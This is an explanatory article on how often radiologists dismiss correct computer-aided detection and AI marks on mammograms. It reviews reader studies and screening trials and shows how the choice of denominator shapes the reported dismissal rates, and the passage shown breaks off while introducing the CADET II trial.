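# Dismissal of Correct Computer-Aided Detection Prompts in Mammography and Clinical Practice

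## What is a computer prompt, and what does it mean to dismiss a correct one?

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that searches a medical image for suspicious areas and marks them for a person to judge. In breast screening, it searches mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. Clinics have had approved systems since 1998. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* (Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker, 2019) reports that CAD was used on 5% of American digital screening mammograms in 2003 and 83% in 2012. Newer deep-learning systems, usually called AI readers, give their own assessment of a whole examination.

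A prompt, or mark, is a sign that the software puts on an image. A reader (the person who interprets the mammogram) dismisses a correct prompt when they see a mark on a real cancer and decide to take no action. The woman gets a normal result, and the cancer is found months or years later.

### How a screening mammogram is read

A standard screening examination has four images, two of each breast. The craniocaudal view shows the breast from above, and the mediolateral oblique view shows it at an angle from the side. The reader looks for masses, distorted tissue and microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium), then makes one decision about the woman, either to recall her for further tests or to return her to routine screening.

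Very few of these women have cancer. England invites women from 50 up to their 71st birthday every three years, and NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026) reports 19,291 cancers for 2024/25, or 9.0 per 1,000 women screened. At that rate, a reader who reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year (roughly the minimum workload in England) sees about 45 cancers, less than one a week.

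A recall is a decision to refer a woman for further checks, and most recalled women do not have cancer. For 2023/24, NHS England (2025) reported 68,664 women referred for further checks and 16,677 cancers, so the positive predictive value of a recall (the share of recalls that find cancer) was about 24%.

### What the marks look like

Older CAD systems used small symbols as prompts. In the system tested in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008), an asterisk meant a possible mass, a solid triangle meant microcalcifications, and a four-pointed star meant both. The symbols appeared on a screen over a reduced copy of the mammogram, and were larger where the algorithm had given the area a higher score. Whoever sets up such a system chooses its sensitivity, and higher sensitivity produces more false marks. Gilbert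 and colleagues set theirs to catch about 85% of masses and 98% of calcifications, and accepted around 2.5 false marks per woman.

AI readers usually mark suspicious areas of a mammogram with boxes. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Google's system on English mammograms. The system takes the four images from an examination, draws boxes around suspicious areas and gives each box a score. The highest score becomes the score for the whole examination, and if it passes a threshold, the system flags the woman for recall. Readers in the study saw the boxes but not the scores, so they knew where to look but not how strongly the system rated each area or why.

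### Three ways of combining people and software

When a single reader uses CAD, the reader first looks through the mammograms unaided and notes any abnormality. The reader then turns on the marks, goes back to each marked place, adds any new finding and decides whether to recall. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* (Nover, Jagtap and colleagues, 2009) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration requires radiologists to interpret a digital mammogram before they see the CAD marks, and forbids them to drop a finding because the software did not mark it. Under those rules the software can only add to what the reader has found. Because the reader looks first, many correct marks fall on something already noted and leave no real decision to make. The decisions that matter here are about marks on places the reader had passed over.

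**Two readers with arbitration.** This arrangement uses no software, but European programmes are now fitting AI into it. European guidelines call for two radiologists to read each mammogram independently, as *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012) notes, and England makes double reading mandatory. Each reader records an opinion, and services can choose whether to hide the first opinion from the second reader. If the readers disagree, a third reader or a small panel decides on recall. Some services also arbitrate cases in which both readers saw an abnormality, to lower a high recall rate. The English programme's *Breast screening: guidance for image reading* (2024) states that arbitration cannot increase the sensitivity of the reading (the share of cancers caught) and can only remove unnecessary recalls, so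 a panel's ordinary work is to dismiss suspicions.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, list three possible uses of AI in a double-reading programme: it can assist a human reader, act as an independent reader, or sort women into those who need one human reader and those who need two. The independent reader matters most for dismissal. In Warren and colleagues' design, a human reader gives the first opinion and the AI replaces the second reader. Cases that meet the local rule for arbitration go to a pair of readers, who look at the current images and any from the previous screen, then see the first reader's opinion and the AI's boxes together, and agree on a decision. The AI could not process 8.7% of the women, for reasons such as breast implants or a non-standard number of images, and those women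 would still need two human readers. A programme can also keep both human readers and add the AI as an extra one.

An AI-only flag is an examination that the AI flags but no human reader does. The panel dismisses the flag if it decides against recall. A reader who dismisses a CAD mark is reconsidering their own reading from a minute earlier, whereas the panel must choose between a colleague's normal reading and an abnormal AI result.

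### When the cancer came to light

Whether a prompt was correct depends on how long follow-up lasts. Recall and further tests confirm a screen-detected cancer straight after the screen. An interval cancer is diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screen. A next-round cancer is found at the following screen, which in England is three years later.

If a panel dismisses an AI flag, the woman has no biopsy, and the flag at first looks like any other false alarm. Only a cancer diagnosed between screens (an interval cancer) or at the next round can reveal that the flag may have been correct. Warren and colleagues therefore counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram. The 723 cancers comprised 352 screen-detected, 136 interval and 235 next-round cancers. Such long follow-up lowers everyone's measured sensitivity. Two human readers with arbitration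 reached only 48%, because nobody caught the interval and next-round cancers at the original screen.

With long follow-up, a cancer diagnosed later may not have been visible on the original mammogram. The English programme's *Breast screening: reporting, classification and monitoring of interval cancers* (2024) reports about 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened. On review, about 80% of these show no cancer on the earlier mammogram, 13% show changes so subtle that most readers would have passed over them, and 7% show a cancer that most readers would have detected. If a computer flagged a mammogram in the 80% group, it may have been right about the woman by luck, since review found no cancer on the image.

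### The right woman or the right spot

Case-level scoring gives the software credit if it flagged a woman who had cancer, while lesion-level scoring gives credit only if the mark was on the cancer. In *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America, the radiologist Manisha Bahl says that case-level scoring may inflate a system's sensitivity because it gives credit even when the annotation has nothing to do with the cancer.

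To decide whether the AI's box was close enough to the expert's, Kelly and colleagues divided the area where the two boxes overlap by the total area they cover, and counted a hit if the result was above 0.1. This threshold is lenient, and a specialist radiologist checked every case below 0.3 by eye. For each cancer, a hit in one of the two views was enough.

The results depend heavily on whether detection is scored by case or by lesion. Before arbitration, in Warren and colleagues' data, Google's system caught 27% of interval cancers and 29% of next-round cancers at case level, but 16% and 15% at lesion level.

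Using the same system and five screening services, Kelly and colleagues found that it flagged 25.0% of the women who went on to have interval cancers. Of those flags, 88.0% were in the correct breast and 58.1% were on the precise lesion. Some must have been luck, because the system also flagged 5.7% of the women who stayed free of cancer. It would presumably flag about that share of any group of women, whatever their mammograms showed, so a little under a quarter of the flags in women with interval cancers would be lucky. If lucky flags fall equally on left and right, about 11% of the flags in these women would be in the wrong breast, and 12% were. The calculation is crude, since some women had several boxes, but the agreement is close enough to warrant caution about calling every such flag a cancer found early.

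A panel that rejects a box around healthy tissue has judged that box correctly, even if the woman has a cancer elsewhere. Gilbert and colleagues' CAD data show how much counting such rejections as dismissals can change the dismissal rate for the same readers and mammograms. Of the 312 women with cancer and complete prompt data, 204 had a prompt somewhere on their mammograms. Readers did not recall 86 of the 204, which looks like a dismissal rate of 42%. But only 119 women had a prompt on the cancer itself, and readers did not recall 22 of them, or 18%.

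### Evidence that can show a dismissal, and evidence that cannot

Much of the research on missed cancers runs software on old mammograms. Bahl's team ran an AI system on three-dimensional mammograms from 224 women who later had interval cancers, and it marked the correct location in 73 of them, as RSNA reported. For *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed 46 interval cancers, of which an AI system had marked the right site in 16 and a wrong site in 11. These results measure how often the software marked the cancer, but they include no dismissals, because no reader saw the marks when first interpreting the mammograms. The AI marked about a third of the cancers in each study, but readers would have caught that many from its marks only if they had accepted every correct one.

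In a reader study, people read examinations with the marks in front of them, but their decisions do not affect patients. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* is an older example. Researchers ran CAD on 120 past examinations, 31 of them from women who later had interval cancers, and it marked the cancer in 16 of the 31 (51.6%). Nineteen radiologists then read the set, giving 589 readings of examinations with cancer (19 readers times 31 cancers). They identified the cancer in 32.2% of these readings without CAD and 42.1% with it. A reader who accepted every correct mark would have identified at least 51.6%. With 16 marked cancers and 19 readers, there were 304 occasions on which a reader had a correct mark to act on, but the readers identified cancers only 248 times with CAD. They must therefore have failed to act on at least 56 correct marks (18%),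 and more if any of the 248 were cancers CAD had not marked. However, a quarter of the examinations in this set came from women with cancer, against about 1 in 100 in real screening.

In live care the decisions are real, but dismissals of correct prompts are hard to count. Nover and colleagues cite one study in which the radiologist rejected 97.4% of CAD marks, but because nearly all CAD marks are false, that figure is almost no guide to how often correct ones are rejected. In the British trial CADET II, as summarised in *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*, one reader with CAD found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and two readers found 7.06, with recall rates of 3.9% and 3.4%. Programme totals like these are useful for choosing between the arrangements, but they don't show how many correct marks the single readers dismissed. Counting those takes a record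 of each mark, what the reader had noted before seeing it, and what happened to the woman afterwards.

### Working out a dismissal rate

Suppose 10 women in a batch have cancer. A reader working alone finds 6 of the cancers. The software marks 8, including 5 that the reader had already found and 3 that the reader had missed. The reader accepts 1 of the 3 new marks.

| Number of cancers | Reader alone | Software | Final decision |
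|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | found | marked | recall |
| 1 | found | not marked | recall |
| 1 | missed | marked | recall |
| 2 | missed | marked | no recall: mark dismissed |
| 1 | missed | not marked | no recall |

The reader has dismissed 2 correct marks, which is 2 in 3 (67%) of the new correct marks and 2 in 8 (25%) of all correct marks. The rate among new marks measures how often the software fails to change the reader's mind when it has something to add. The rate among all correct marks also counts 5 cancers on which the reader's decision did not need to change. A dismissal rate is therefore of little use without its denominator, since an author could quote 67% to suggest that readers ignore computers or 25% to suggest that they mostly heed them.

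The same ten cancers also show why software can look more helpful when it is run after the reading than it is in use. It marks 3 of the 4 cancers that the reader missed, which could be reported as catching 75% of missed cancers. When the reader used the software, the number of cancers found rose from 6 to 7.

Gilbert and colleagues' 18% is the dismissal rate for all correct marks. The original readers had detected 80 of the 119 correctly marked cancers in 1996, so the new readers probably saw many of those 80 without help. If the new readers recalled every cancer they had spotted unaided, all 22 dismissals were of marks on cancers they had not spotted, and the dismissal rate for those marks was higher than 18%, perhaps much higher.

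When AI acts as a reader, the local arbitration rule can determine which correct flags make up the denominator of a dismissal rate. One of Warren and colleagues' two London centres sent only disagreements to arbitration, so a correct AI flag reached the panel only if the first reader had not recalled the woman. The other centre sent every recall to the panel, including those on which the reader and the AI agreed. A dismissal rate for that panel would mix flags that only the AI had raised with flags that a human reader had already backed.

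## How often do readers dismiss correct marks in controlled tests?

Around 2000, published evidence gave radiologists reason to hope that CAD would catch most of the cancers they were missing. Warren Burhenne, Wood and colleagues (2000), in *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography*, collected 1,083 cancers found at screening at 13 facilities and obtained an earlier mammogram for 427 of them. In retrospect, they could see the cancer on 286. Panels of radiologists read those earlier mammograms blind and judged that 115 warranted a recall. CAD marked 89 of the 115, or 77%.

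The researchers counted 427 cancers that radiologists at these facilities had found and 115 that they had missed, a false-negative rate of 21%. They concluded that CAD could cut that rate by 77%, to about 5%. They also expected no extra recalls, because 14 radiologists had recalled 8.3% of women before they had the software and 7.6% afterwards.

Birdwell, Ikeda and colleagues (2001), in *Mammographic characteristics of 115 missed cancers later detected with screening mammography*, examined what is evidently the same collection in more detail. CAD marked 30 of 35 missed calcifications and 58 of 80 missed masses. When two radiologists guessed why a colleague had missed a mass, they most often suggested a distracting lesion elsewhere on the image. If that is how radiologists miss cancers, a mark is close to an ideal remedy, since the radiologist only has to look at the marked spot. Similar optimism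 persisted in 2004, when RSNA's *Computers Significantly Increase Breast Cancer Detection Rate* reported that CAD had identified 71% of cancers missed by two readers.

But the 77% turns into a 77% cut in missed cancers only if radiologists accept every correct mark.

The AI systems that researchers now run on old mammograms mark a smaller share, about a third of interval cancers both in the American study that RSNA reported and in the Norwegian *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*. The drop probably owes more to the choice of cancers than to the software. The 115 cancers from 2000 were all ones that a panel thought worth recalling, whereas a set of interval cancers includes many that nobody can see on the earlier image. The Norwegian radiologists judged that 18 of their 46 cancers had shown obvious or subtle but significant signs at screening,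 and the AI had correctly marked 10 of those 18. That is 22% of all 46. The matching calculation for 2000 is 89 of 427, or 21%. (The comparison is rough, because screening found the 427 cancers and the 46 came to light between screens.)

*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports an even wider gap between flagging the woman and marking the cancer. At Johns Hopkins, the AI gave an intermediate or elevated risk score to 10 of 18 women who went on to have interval cancers, but it marked the cancer itself in only 3. The radiologists had the AI's output when they first read these mammograms, so they may well have seen those three marks and dismissed them, but three cases are too few to estimate a dismissal rate.

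### Eight radiologists and 69 missed cancers

Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues (2012), in *Clinically missed cancer*, tested whether radiologists recognise correct marks by showing them the marks and recording their answers, using 300 film examinations. Radiologists had previously read 234 of these as normal, and the women stayed free of cancer for at least two years. The other 66 came from women whose cancers radiologists had missed in ordinary practice. Three of those women had two cancers, making 69 in all. For 256 of the examinations, readers also had the previous mammogram.

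Eight radiologists read the set. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists prove hasty in dismissing breast CAD*, a report of the 2006 conference talk on the same experiment, each radiologist graded each examination unaided, checked the marks from a CAD system that was state of the art in 2003, and then graded the examination again. For each suspicious lesion, the radiologist recorded its location and their confidence that the woman should come back for further tests. CAD made about 600 false marks on the set, or two per woman.

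The researchers summarised performance with a figure of merit from a method called jackknife alternative free-response receiver operating characteristic analysis. Despite the name, the idea is simple. Pick one cancer and one normal examination at random. Take the confidence rating that the reader gave the cancer, and the highest rating that the reader gave to anything on the normal examination. The figure of merit is the probability that the cancer has the higher rating. As a formula, for N normal examinations with highest ratings x and L cancers with ratings y:

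figure of merit = (1 / (N × L)) × sum over all pairs of ψ(x, y)

Here ψ is 1 if y is greater than x, ½ if they are equal and 0 if y is smaller. Anything the reader did not mark ranks below every rating. A reader who marked nothing at all would tie every pair and score 0.5. (The "jackknife" is the way of estimating uncertainty, by leaving out one case at a time and recalculating.)

This measure suits CAD because it rises when radiologists accept good advice and falls when they accept bad advice. When a radiologist accepts a correct mark on an overlooked cancer, that cancer gains a rating and outranks more of the normal examinations. Accepting a false mark on a normal examination raises that examination's highest rating, so it outranks more of the cancers.

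The average figure of merit was 0.641 without CAD and 0.659 with it. Pairing each of the 69 cancers with each of the 234 normal examinations gives 16,146 pairs, so CAD produced a net improvement in the ranking of about 290 pairs. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was −0.001 to 0.036 (p = 0.06), so the data are compatible with no net gain and also with twice the observed gain.

In relative terms, sensitivity rose by 9.9% (interval 3.4% to 19%) and the recall rate by 12.1% (7.3% to 20%). In absolute terms, sensitivity rose from 55% to 61% and the average radiologist recalled 86 women instead of 76, according to *AJR*, a Health Imaging news report on the paper.

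### The 71%

The experiment's best-known result is that radiologists ignored 71% of correct computer prompts, but this figure excludes the many correct prompts on cancers they had already found without CAD. According to the researchers, quoted in Health Imaging, each radiologist found an average of 3.75 more cancers with CAD and ignored correct marks on an average of 9.25 others that they had overlooked. The 71% is 9.25 out of the combined 13.

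These figures imply that a radiologist reading alone, at 55% sensitivity, missed about 31 of the 69 cancers, and that CAD had marked about 13 of those 31. Across all eight radiologists, there were 104 cases in which a correct mark could have led a radiologist to detect a missed cancer, and it did so in 30. If it had done so in all 104, average sensitivity would have reached about 74%.

MEDLINE, the American index of medical papers, tags the abstract's closing sentence as corrected. In the corrected version, radiologists failed to recognise a correct prompt "in 71% of missed cancer cases". That is still literally wrong, because 71% of the 31 cancers that a radiologist missed would be 22, and only 13 of the 31 had a mark. The line in the results, that radiologists ignored 71% of correct prompts, is also wrong, because it seems to include the marks on cancers they had already found.

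If radiologists had accepted marks at the 29% rate seen in this experiment, CAD would have helped them catch about 26 of the 115 missed cancers, and the false-negative rate would have fallen from 21% to about 16%, not to the 5% projected in 2000. This calculation may slightly understate CAD's benefit, because a panel had judged all 115 cancers worth a recall, whereas Nishikawa and colleagues required only that at least one of two radiologists could see the cancer in retrospect.

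Health Imaging reported that less experienced radiologists relied on CAD more, got more help from it and ignored fewer correct marks. The study had only eight readers, so this is weak evidence at most.

### Marks on one view

A cancer visible on both the craniocaudal and the mediolateral oblique view may get a CAD mark on both or on only one. In the 2006 conference talk, Nishikawa reported that radiologists were twice as likely to reject a correct prompt when the cancer was visible in two views and CAD had marked it in one. (The analysis was an early one. It put the overall dismissal rate at 70%, and sensitivity at 58% without CAD and 64% with it.)

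He explained that cancers marked on one view are often very subtle, so the radiologist may think them insignificant, while cancers marked on both are more conspicuous. He also called for software that correlates the two views. These points are somewhat in tension, because if subtlety alone explains the dismissals, a second mark on the same cancer might not persuade anyone. Better software would help a lot if radiologists instead treat the missing second mark as evidence against the first. The conference result can't distinguish between these explanations, since nobody varied the number of marks on the same cancer.

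One-view marks are common. At the same meeting, Stamatia Destounis, a radiologist in Rochester, New York, presented a test of CAD on digital mammograms in which 65% of masses were marked on only one view, Diagnostic Imaging reported. She warned that a radiologist who is undecided about something on one view may let CAD tip the decision against further tests. The problem remains with newer software. In the Norwegian review, 10 of the 16 interval cancers that the AI located correctly matched on only one view.

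### Nineteen radiologists in Tuscany

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, the Italian experiment with interval cancers, provides a second estimate, though only indirectly. The simplest minimum is that readers dismissed 18% of correct marks. This is very generous to the readers, because it assumes that all 248 of their detections with CAD were of cancers that CAD had marked, and they certainly found some that it had not.

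The paper has enough detail for a better estimate, but its numbers conflict. The results section lists 16 of the 31 cancers as marked, but its breakdown includes only 15, with 10 of the 11 cancers that were clearly visible at screening and 5 of the 20 that showed minimal signs. The discussion gives a marking rate of 48.3%, which also corresponds to 15 of 31, and mentions 16 cancers that CAD did not mark. CAD very probably marked 15 cancers and left 16 unmarked.

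On that count, there were 16 × 19 = 304 readings of unmarked cancers, and the radiologists working alone detected 77 of them. The other 113 of their 190 unaided detections must have been among the 15 × 19 = 285 readings of marked cancers, so they overlooked a marked cancer 172 times. With CAD, total detections rose by 58. Even if all 58 were responses to correct marks, 114 of the 172 marks brought no detection. Readers therefore dismissed at least 66% of the marks on cancers they had overlooked, and at least 40% of all correct marks.

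This figure is a minimum because the researchers counted any cancer that a radiologist detected in the unaided session as detected with CAD too. They did this because CAD is only supposed to add findings. The published totals therefore omit any marked cancer that a radiologist found without CAD but rejected with it.

The 11 clearly visible cancers allow a check that does not depend on the disputed count. Blind reviewers had seen an abnormality in each that called for further assessment, and CAD marked 10 of them. Across all 11 cancers, the radiologists' detection rate was 50.2% of readings alone and 62.6% with CAD. The rate with CAD amounts to 131 detections, so at most 131 of the 190 readings with a correct mark ended in detection. In at least 59 of those readings (31%), the radiologist passed over a marked cancer.

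These results call for caution. The radiologists read with CAD one to two weeks after reading without it, so the estimate counts any change between sessions as an effect of the software. They viewed the marks on paper printouts after only a short demonstration, and for 18 of the 31 cancers they had a single oblique view. Still, the estimate is close to the Chicago one, which came from a different CAD system, different readers and another country's film archive.

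### Do readers just ignore the computer?

Some evidence suggests that radiologists paid little attention to CAD. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of computer-aided detection systems on radiologist accuracy with digital mammography*, tested two CAD systems and found that radiologists rarely changed their decisions after seeing the marks. The area under the curve (the chance that a reader rates a random cancer case above a random normal one) rose from 0.71 to 0.72 with each system, and neither change was statistically significant.

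But other experiments found that readers responded to the software quite strongly, and often in ways that its makers did not intend. In the Italian experiment, the radiologists detected 77 of the 304 readings of unmarked cancers when they worked alone, and only 31 when they had a CAD printout with no mark on the cancer. They seem to have taken a clean printout as reassurance. (The published sensitivity figures leave this drop out, again because CAD was supposed only to add.)

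Patient Care Online's *Mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer* reported the same asymmetry in another test. For cancers that appeared within a year and that CAD had marked, radiologists' sensitivity was 82.7% without the software and 83.1% with it. For unmarked cancers, sensitivity fell from 37.4% to 30.1%. Radiologists failed to act on about 17% of the marked cancers whether or not they saw the marks, and when using the software they missed about a fifth of the unmarked cancers they would otherwise have found.

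In the largest of these experiments, conducted in Britain, 50 readers (radiologists, radiographers and breast clinicians) judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, with and without CAD. The standard analysis showed no net effect, but Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues suspected that effects in opposite directions were cancelling out in the average. According to a 2008 AuntMinnieEurope article, they went back to the readers' original notes and extracted 5,839 reports of individual features for 59 of the 60 cancers.

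Readers were more likely to note a feature and think it suspicious if CAD had marked it. They recalled more women when CAD marked areas without cancer. When CAD did not mark a case, readers became less likely to recall it, whether or not the woman had cancer. Readers who could tell cancers from non-cancers well without CAD changed their answers less in response to wrong marks.

Alberdi considered the increased suspicion an unintended effect, because he thought CAD was meant to draw the reader's attention to a feature and leave the judgement to the reader. A radiologist in the audience who used CAD regularly disagreed, saying, "That is exactly what CAD is for." If Alberdi is right, a radiologist who looks at a marked cancer and decides it is harmless has used the software correctly but misread the image. If the mark is also evidence of cancer, the radiologist has made a second mistake by giving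 that evidence too little weight.

The re-analysis did not produce a dismissal rate, but it showed a problem with counting dismissals by case. In 13.5% of recalls, the reader recalled the woman for a lesion other than the cancer. A reader can therefore reject a correct mark, recall the woman for a harmless feature, and be counted as having detected the cancer. In a clinic, further tests might still find the cancer, but a case-level count would not include the dismissed mark.

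### Second readers and an AI first reader

The nearest equivalent for AI is a French experiment reported in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026). It used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancers that screening had found. Either the AI or one of five radiologists read each examination first and drew boxes around anything suspicious. Then each of four other radiologists, acting as second reader, saw the mammogram with the boxes and could accept, dismiss or add boxes. The second reader's decision was final.

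The researchers randomly assigned half of each second reader's cases to have annotations from the AI and half from a person. They also randomised disclosure, so that the second reader knew the source in half the cases. All boxes looked alike, so the second reader could not tell the source from their style.

There were 1,760 double readings, scored by breast. The first reader correctly identified a cancer in 316 of them, and the second reader agreed in 303. The other 13 were all cancers that the AI had marked, so second readers dismissed no correct marks from a human first reader.

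The AI made about half of the 316 correct first readings, so second readers dismissed around 8% of its correct marks. That is far below 71%, but they dismissed none of the human first readers' correct marks. If each dismissal had been equally likely to involve the AI or a human, all 13 would have involved the AI about once in 8,000 tries. The true odds are less extreme because the four second readers saw the same women, so one hard cancer could account for several of the 13.

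Suspicion of AI does not explain the dismissals very well, since seven of them happened when the second reader knew that the marks came from the AI and six when the source was hidden. The dismissed cancers were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. Something about the AI's correct marks, or about the false ones around them, may have made second readers doubt the correct marks even without knowing their source. One possible reason is that the AI produced more false positives than the human first readers did.

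In the same experiment, second readers were about twice as likely to reach the right answer when the AI was wrong as when a human was equally wrong. Whatever led them to reject 13 correct marks also seems to have helped them reject many incorrect ones.

### Why the rates differ so much

| Experiment | Cancers in the set | Dismissal rate, marks on cancers the reader had overlooked | Dismissal rate, all correct marks |
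|---|---|---|---|
| Nishikawa and colleagues | missed in the clinic | 71% | not reported |
| *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* | interval cancers | at least 66% | at least 40% |
| Gilbert and colleagues | about two-thirds of those marked had been found at the original screen | not reported | 18% |
| Patient Care Online | appeared within a year | not reported | about 17% |
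| Sossavi and colleagues | found at screening | not reported | about 8% |

Part of the spread comes from differences in the denominators. In the Chicago experiment, each radiologist found about 38 cancers without CAD. If CAD had marked all of those as well as the 13 overlooked ones, the radiologist's 9.25 dismissals would be 18% of all correct marks, the same figure Gilbert and colleagues reported. CAD surely did not mark all 38, so the real rate was higher, but much of the gap between 18% and 71% would disappear if every study used the same denominator.

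The kind of cancer explains much of the rest. In Gilbert and colleagues' experiment, CAD marked 94% of the cancers found at the original 1996 screen and 17% of those found later, so most of its correct marks were on cancers that readers had already caught. If the new readers accepted all of those marks, the 22 dismissals would all have been among the 39 later cancers that CAD marked, a dismissal rate of 56%. That is an upper limit, because some of the 22 were probably on cancers found in 1996.

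The way those cancers were selected helps explain why they are hard to accept. The Chicago set consisted of cancers on mammograms that a radiologist had already called normal, and the 71% includes only those that a second radiologist, in the experiment, also missed. This selection removes nearly all the cancers with a textbook appearance, so the radiologist must decide whether to recall a woman for one of the ambiguous shapes that remain. Sossavi and colleagues used cancers selected in the opposite way, since a screening radiologist had already recalled every one of them. AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored?* reports that even in live use, where most marked cancers were fairly obvious, readers in the CADET II trial ignored subtle ones far more often than the rest (12 of 31).

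Training does not explain the pattern. Gilbert and colleagues' readers practised for two months on sets in which the share of cancers fell from 25% to 5%, so that they would learn to dismiss marks when cancer is rare. They still dismissed fewer correct marks than the Italian radiologists, who had only a brief demonstration.

The effect of the test setting on these rates is harder to determine. Recalls in an experiment have no consequences for patients, and the readers recalled women freely. The Italian radiologists recalled 16.9% of the healthy women without CAD and 23.9% with it, while single readers in CADET II recalled 3.9% of all the women they screened. Radiologists who recall so many healthy women will probably accept some correct marks that they would dismiss in a clinic, so for a cancer of a given difficulty, an experiment is more likely to underestimate the dismissal rate than to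 overestimate it. On the other hand, the test contained only cancers that a colleague had missed, which are probably harder to recognize than the usual mix in a clinic.

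## What became of correct marks when CAD entered routine screening?

To measure the effect of CAD in live screening, researchers had radiologists record whether they would recall each woman, first after reading the mammogram unaided and again after checking the CAD marks. If the decision changed from no recall to recall, the researchers credited CAD with any cancer then found.

This sequential design also lets researchers count dismissals, but only if they save the marks and follow up the women who were not recalled. Without the follow-up, they learn only about the correct marks that readers accepted.

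The design also depends on radiologists reading with their usual care before they see the CAD marks. In a talk reported by AuntMinnie (2011), Robert Nishikawa, who led the Chicago experiment behind the 71% figure, described two ways this can go wrong. Radiologists who know they will get another look may skim the mammogram at first, so CAD gets credit for cancers that a careful reader would have found without it. Or they may read with unusual care because they don't want colleagues to see how many cancers the software found for them. He admired how Fiona Gilbert's group withheld the CAD output in a small fraction of cases so that readers could not count on a second look.

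### One year in Plano, Texas

In the best-known sequential study, Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey read the mammograms of 12,860 women over a year at a community breast centre in Plano. They reported in 2001 that, with CAD, the recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7% and the number of cancers detected rose by 19.5%. The share of biopsies that found cancer stayed at 38%, and the share of cancers at an early stage (0 or I) rose from 73% to 78%. Freer presented the results at a radiology congress and said that no other new technology had raised his centre's detection by 20% at one time, according to CancerNetwork's *Use of CAD Increases Early Detection of Breast Cancer by 20%*.

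The recall figures imply about 150 extra recalls with CAD, which found eight extra cancers, or one in 19. The unaided recalls had found 41 cancers among about 840 women, or one in 20. The extra recalls therefore found cancer at about the same rate as the unaided ones, which is a good result for CAD. But eight is a small number, consistent with a true gain in cancers detected of anywhere from about 8% to 38%.

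Nover and colleagues report that the radiologist alone detected 41 of the 49 cancers and that CAD marked 40. The radiologist therefore needed the CAD mark to detect eight cancers. Of the 41 that the radiologist detected alone, CAD marked 32 and missed nine.

None of the 40 marked cancers was dismissed, but that is because the 49 cancers in the study were the ones the centre found. A cancer whose correct mark the radiologist rejected would not be among them. The study measured recall, biopsy yield, detection and stage, none of which counts cancers that surfaced afterwards.

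The 97.4% rejection rate also comes from the Plano study. At two marks per woman, a typical rate for CAD of that period, the radiologists would have seen about 25,700 marks. Even if CAD had marked each of the 40 cancers on two views, only 80 marks, or 0.3%, would have been correct. If the radiologists had rejected all 80 and treated every other mark as they did, the rejection rate would have been 97.7%. The rate is therefore nearly the same whether readers accept all the correct marks or none of them.

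Nishikawa's estimate that radiologists miss probably less than one cancer per 1,000 women screened allows a better estimate of the Plano dismissals. At that rate, the Plano radiologists would have missed at most 13 cancers without CAD. CAD led them to eight, so they could have rejected correct marks on at most five, or 38% of the cancers they had overlooked. That is about half the Chicago rate. Either the Plano cancers were easier to accept once marked, or the radiologists overlooked more than 13 on the unaided reading, perhaps because they knew that the marks were coming.

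### Other sequential studies

In *Screening mammograms*, Morton, Whaley and colleagues used the same design on 21,349 mammograms from 18,096 women. They too set out to measure detection, recall and positive predictive value, so their main results leave out the marks that readers rejected.

A Spanish screening programme came closer to recording the readers' own view. AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD with single reader works for breast screening, Spanish say* reported 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with one reader using CAD, compared with 5.25 in an earlier period of double reading. (The table gives these figures as percentages, which can't be right.) The researchers did not attribute the increase to CAD, because no reader reported that it had pointed out a cancer they had not already seen. Readers made 25 "type C" recalls, evidently those prompted by a CAD mark, and none of those women had cancer.

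Finding no cancers in 25 CAD-led recalls is weaker evidence against CAD than it first appears. If one CAD-led recall in 19 finds a cancer, as in Plano, then 25 such recalls would find none about a quarter of the time. The 25 recalls also exclude the marks that readers looked at and rejected, some of which may have been on cancers.

Nishikawa pooled seven large sequential studies and found that CAD raised sensitivity by a relative 9.3% (range 6.3% to 12.9%) and recalls by 12.4% (9.5% to 17.1%). These figures allow a rough estimate of how often radiologists dismiss correct prompts in practice. *In CAD We Trust?* (Yeager, 2012), an interview with Nishikawa, gives a rate of about four cancers per 1,000 women screened, of which a radiologist may miss one. If the radiologist finds three unaided, a 9.3% gain is 0.28 of a cancer per 1,000 women, so CAD helps radiologists find about 28% of the cancers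 they would otherwise miss.

The share of missed cancers that CAD had marked is less certain. It was about 42% in the Chicago experiment and 77% in the collection of missed cancers from 2000. At 42%, readers would have dismissed about a third of the correct marks on cancers they had overlooked, and at 77%, nearly two-thirds. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the number of cancers. With five per 1,000 women instead of four, and still one missed, readers would have dismissed between 11% and 52% of these marks. The estimate also takes the unaided readings at face value.

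### The cancers that one reader with CAD missed

The most direct count of what became of correct marks comes from CADET II, a British trial that recruited 31,057 women at three screening centres between September 2006 and August 2007. The trial randomly allocated them to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in the ratio 1:1:28, so 28,204 women had their mammograms read both ways.

Because the same women had both kinds of reading, the double readers could recall a woman whose cancer the CAD reader had passed over. A dismissed prompt could therefore be discovered without years of follow-up.

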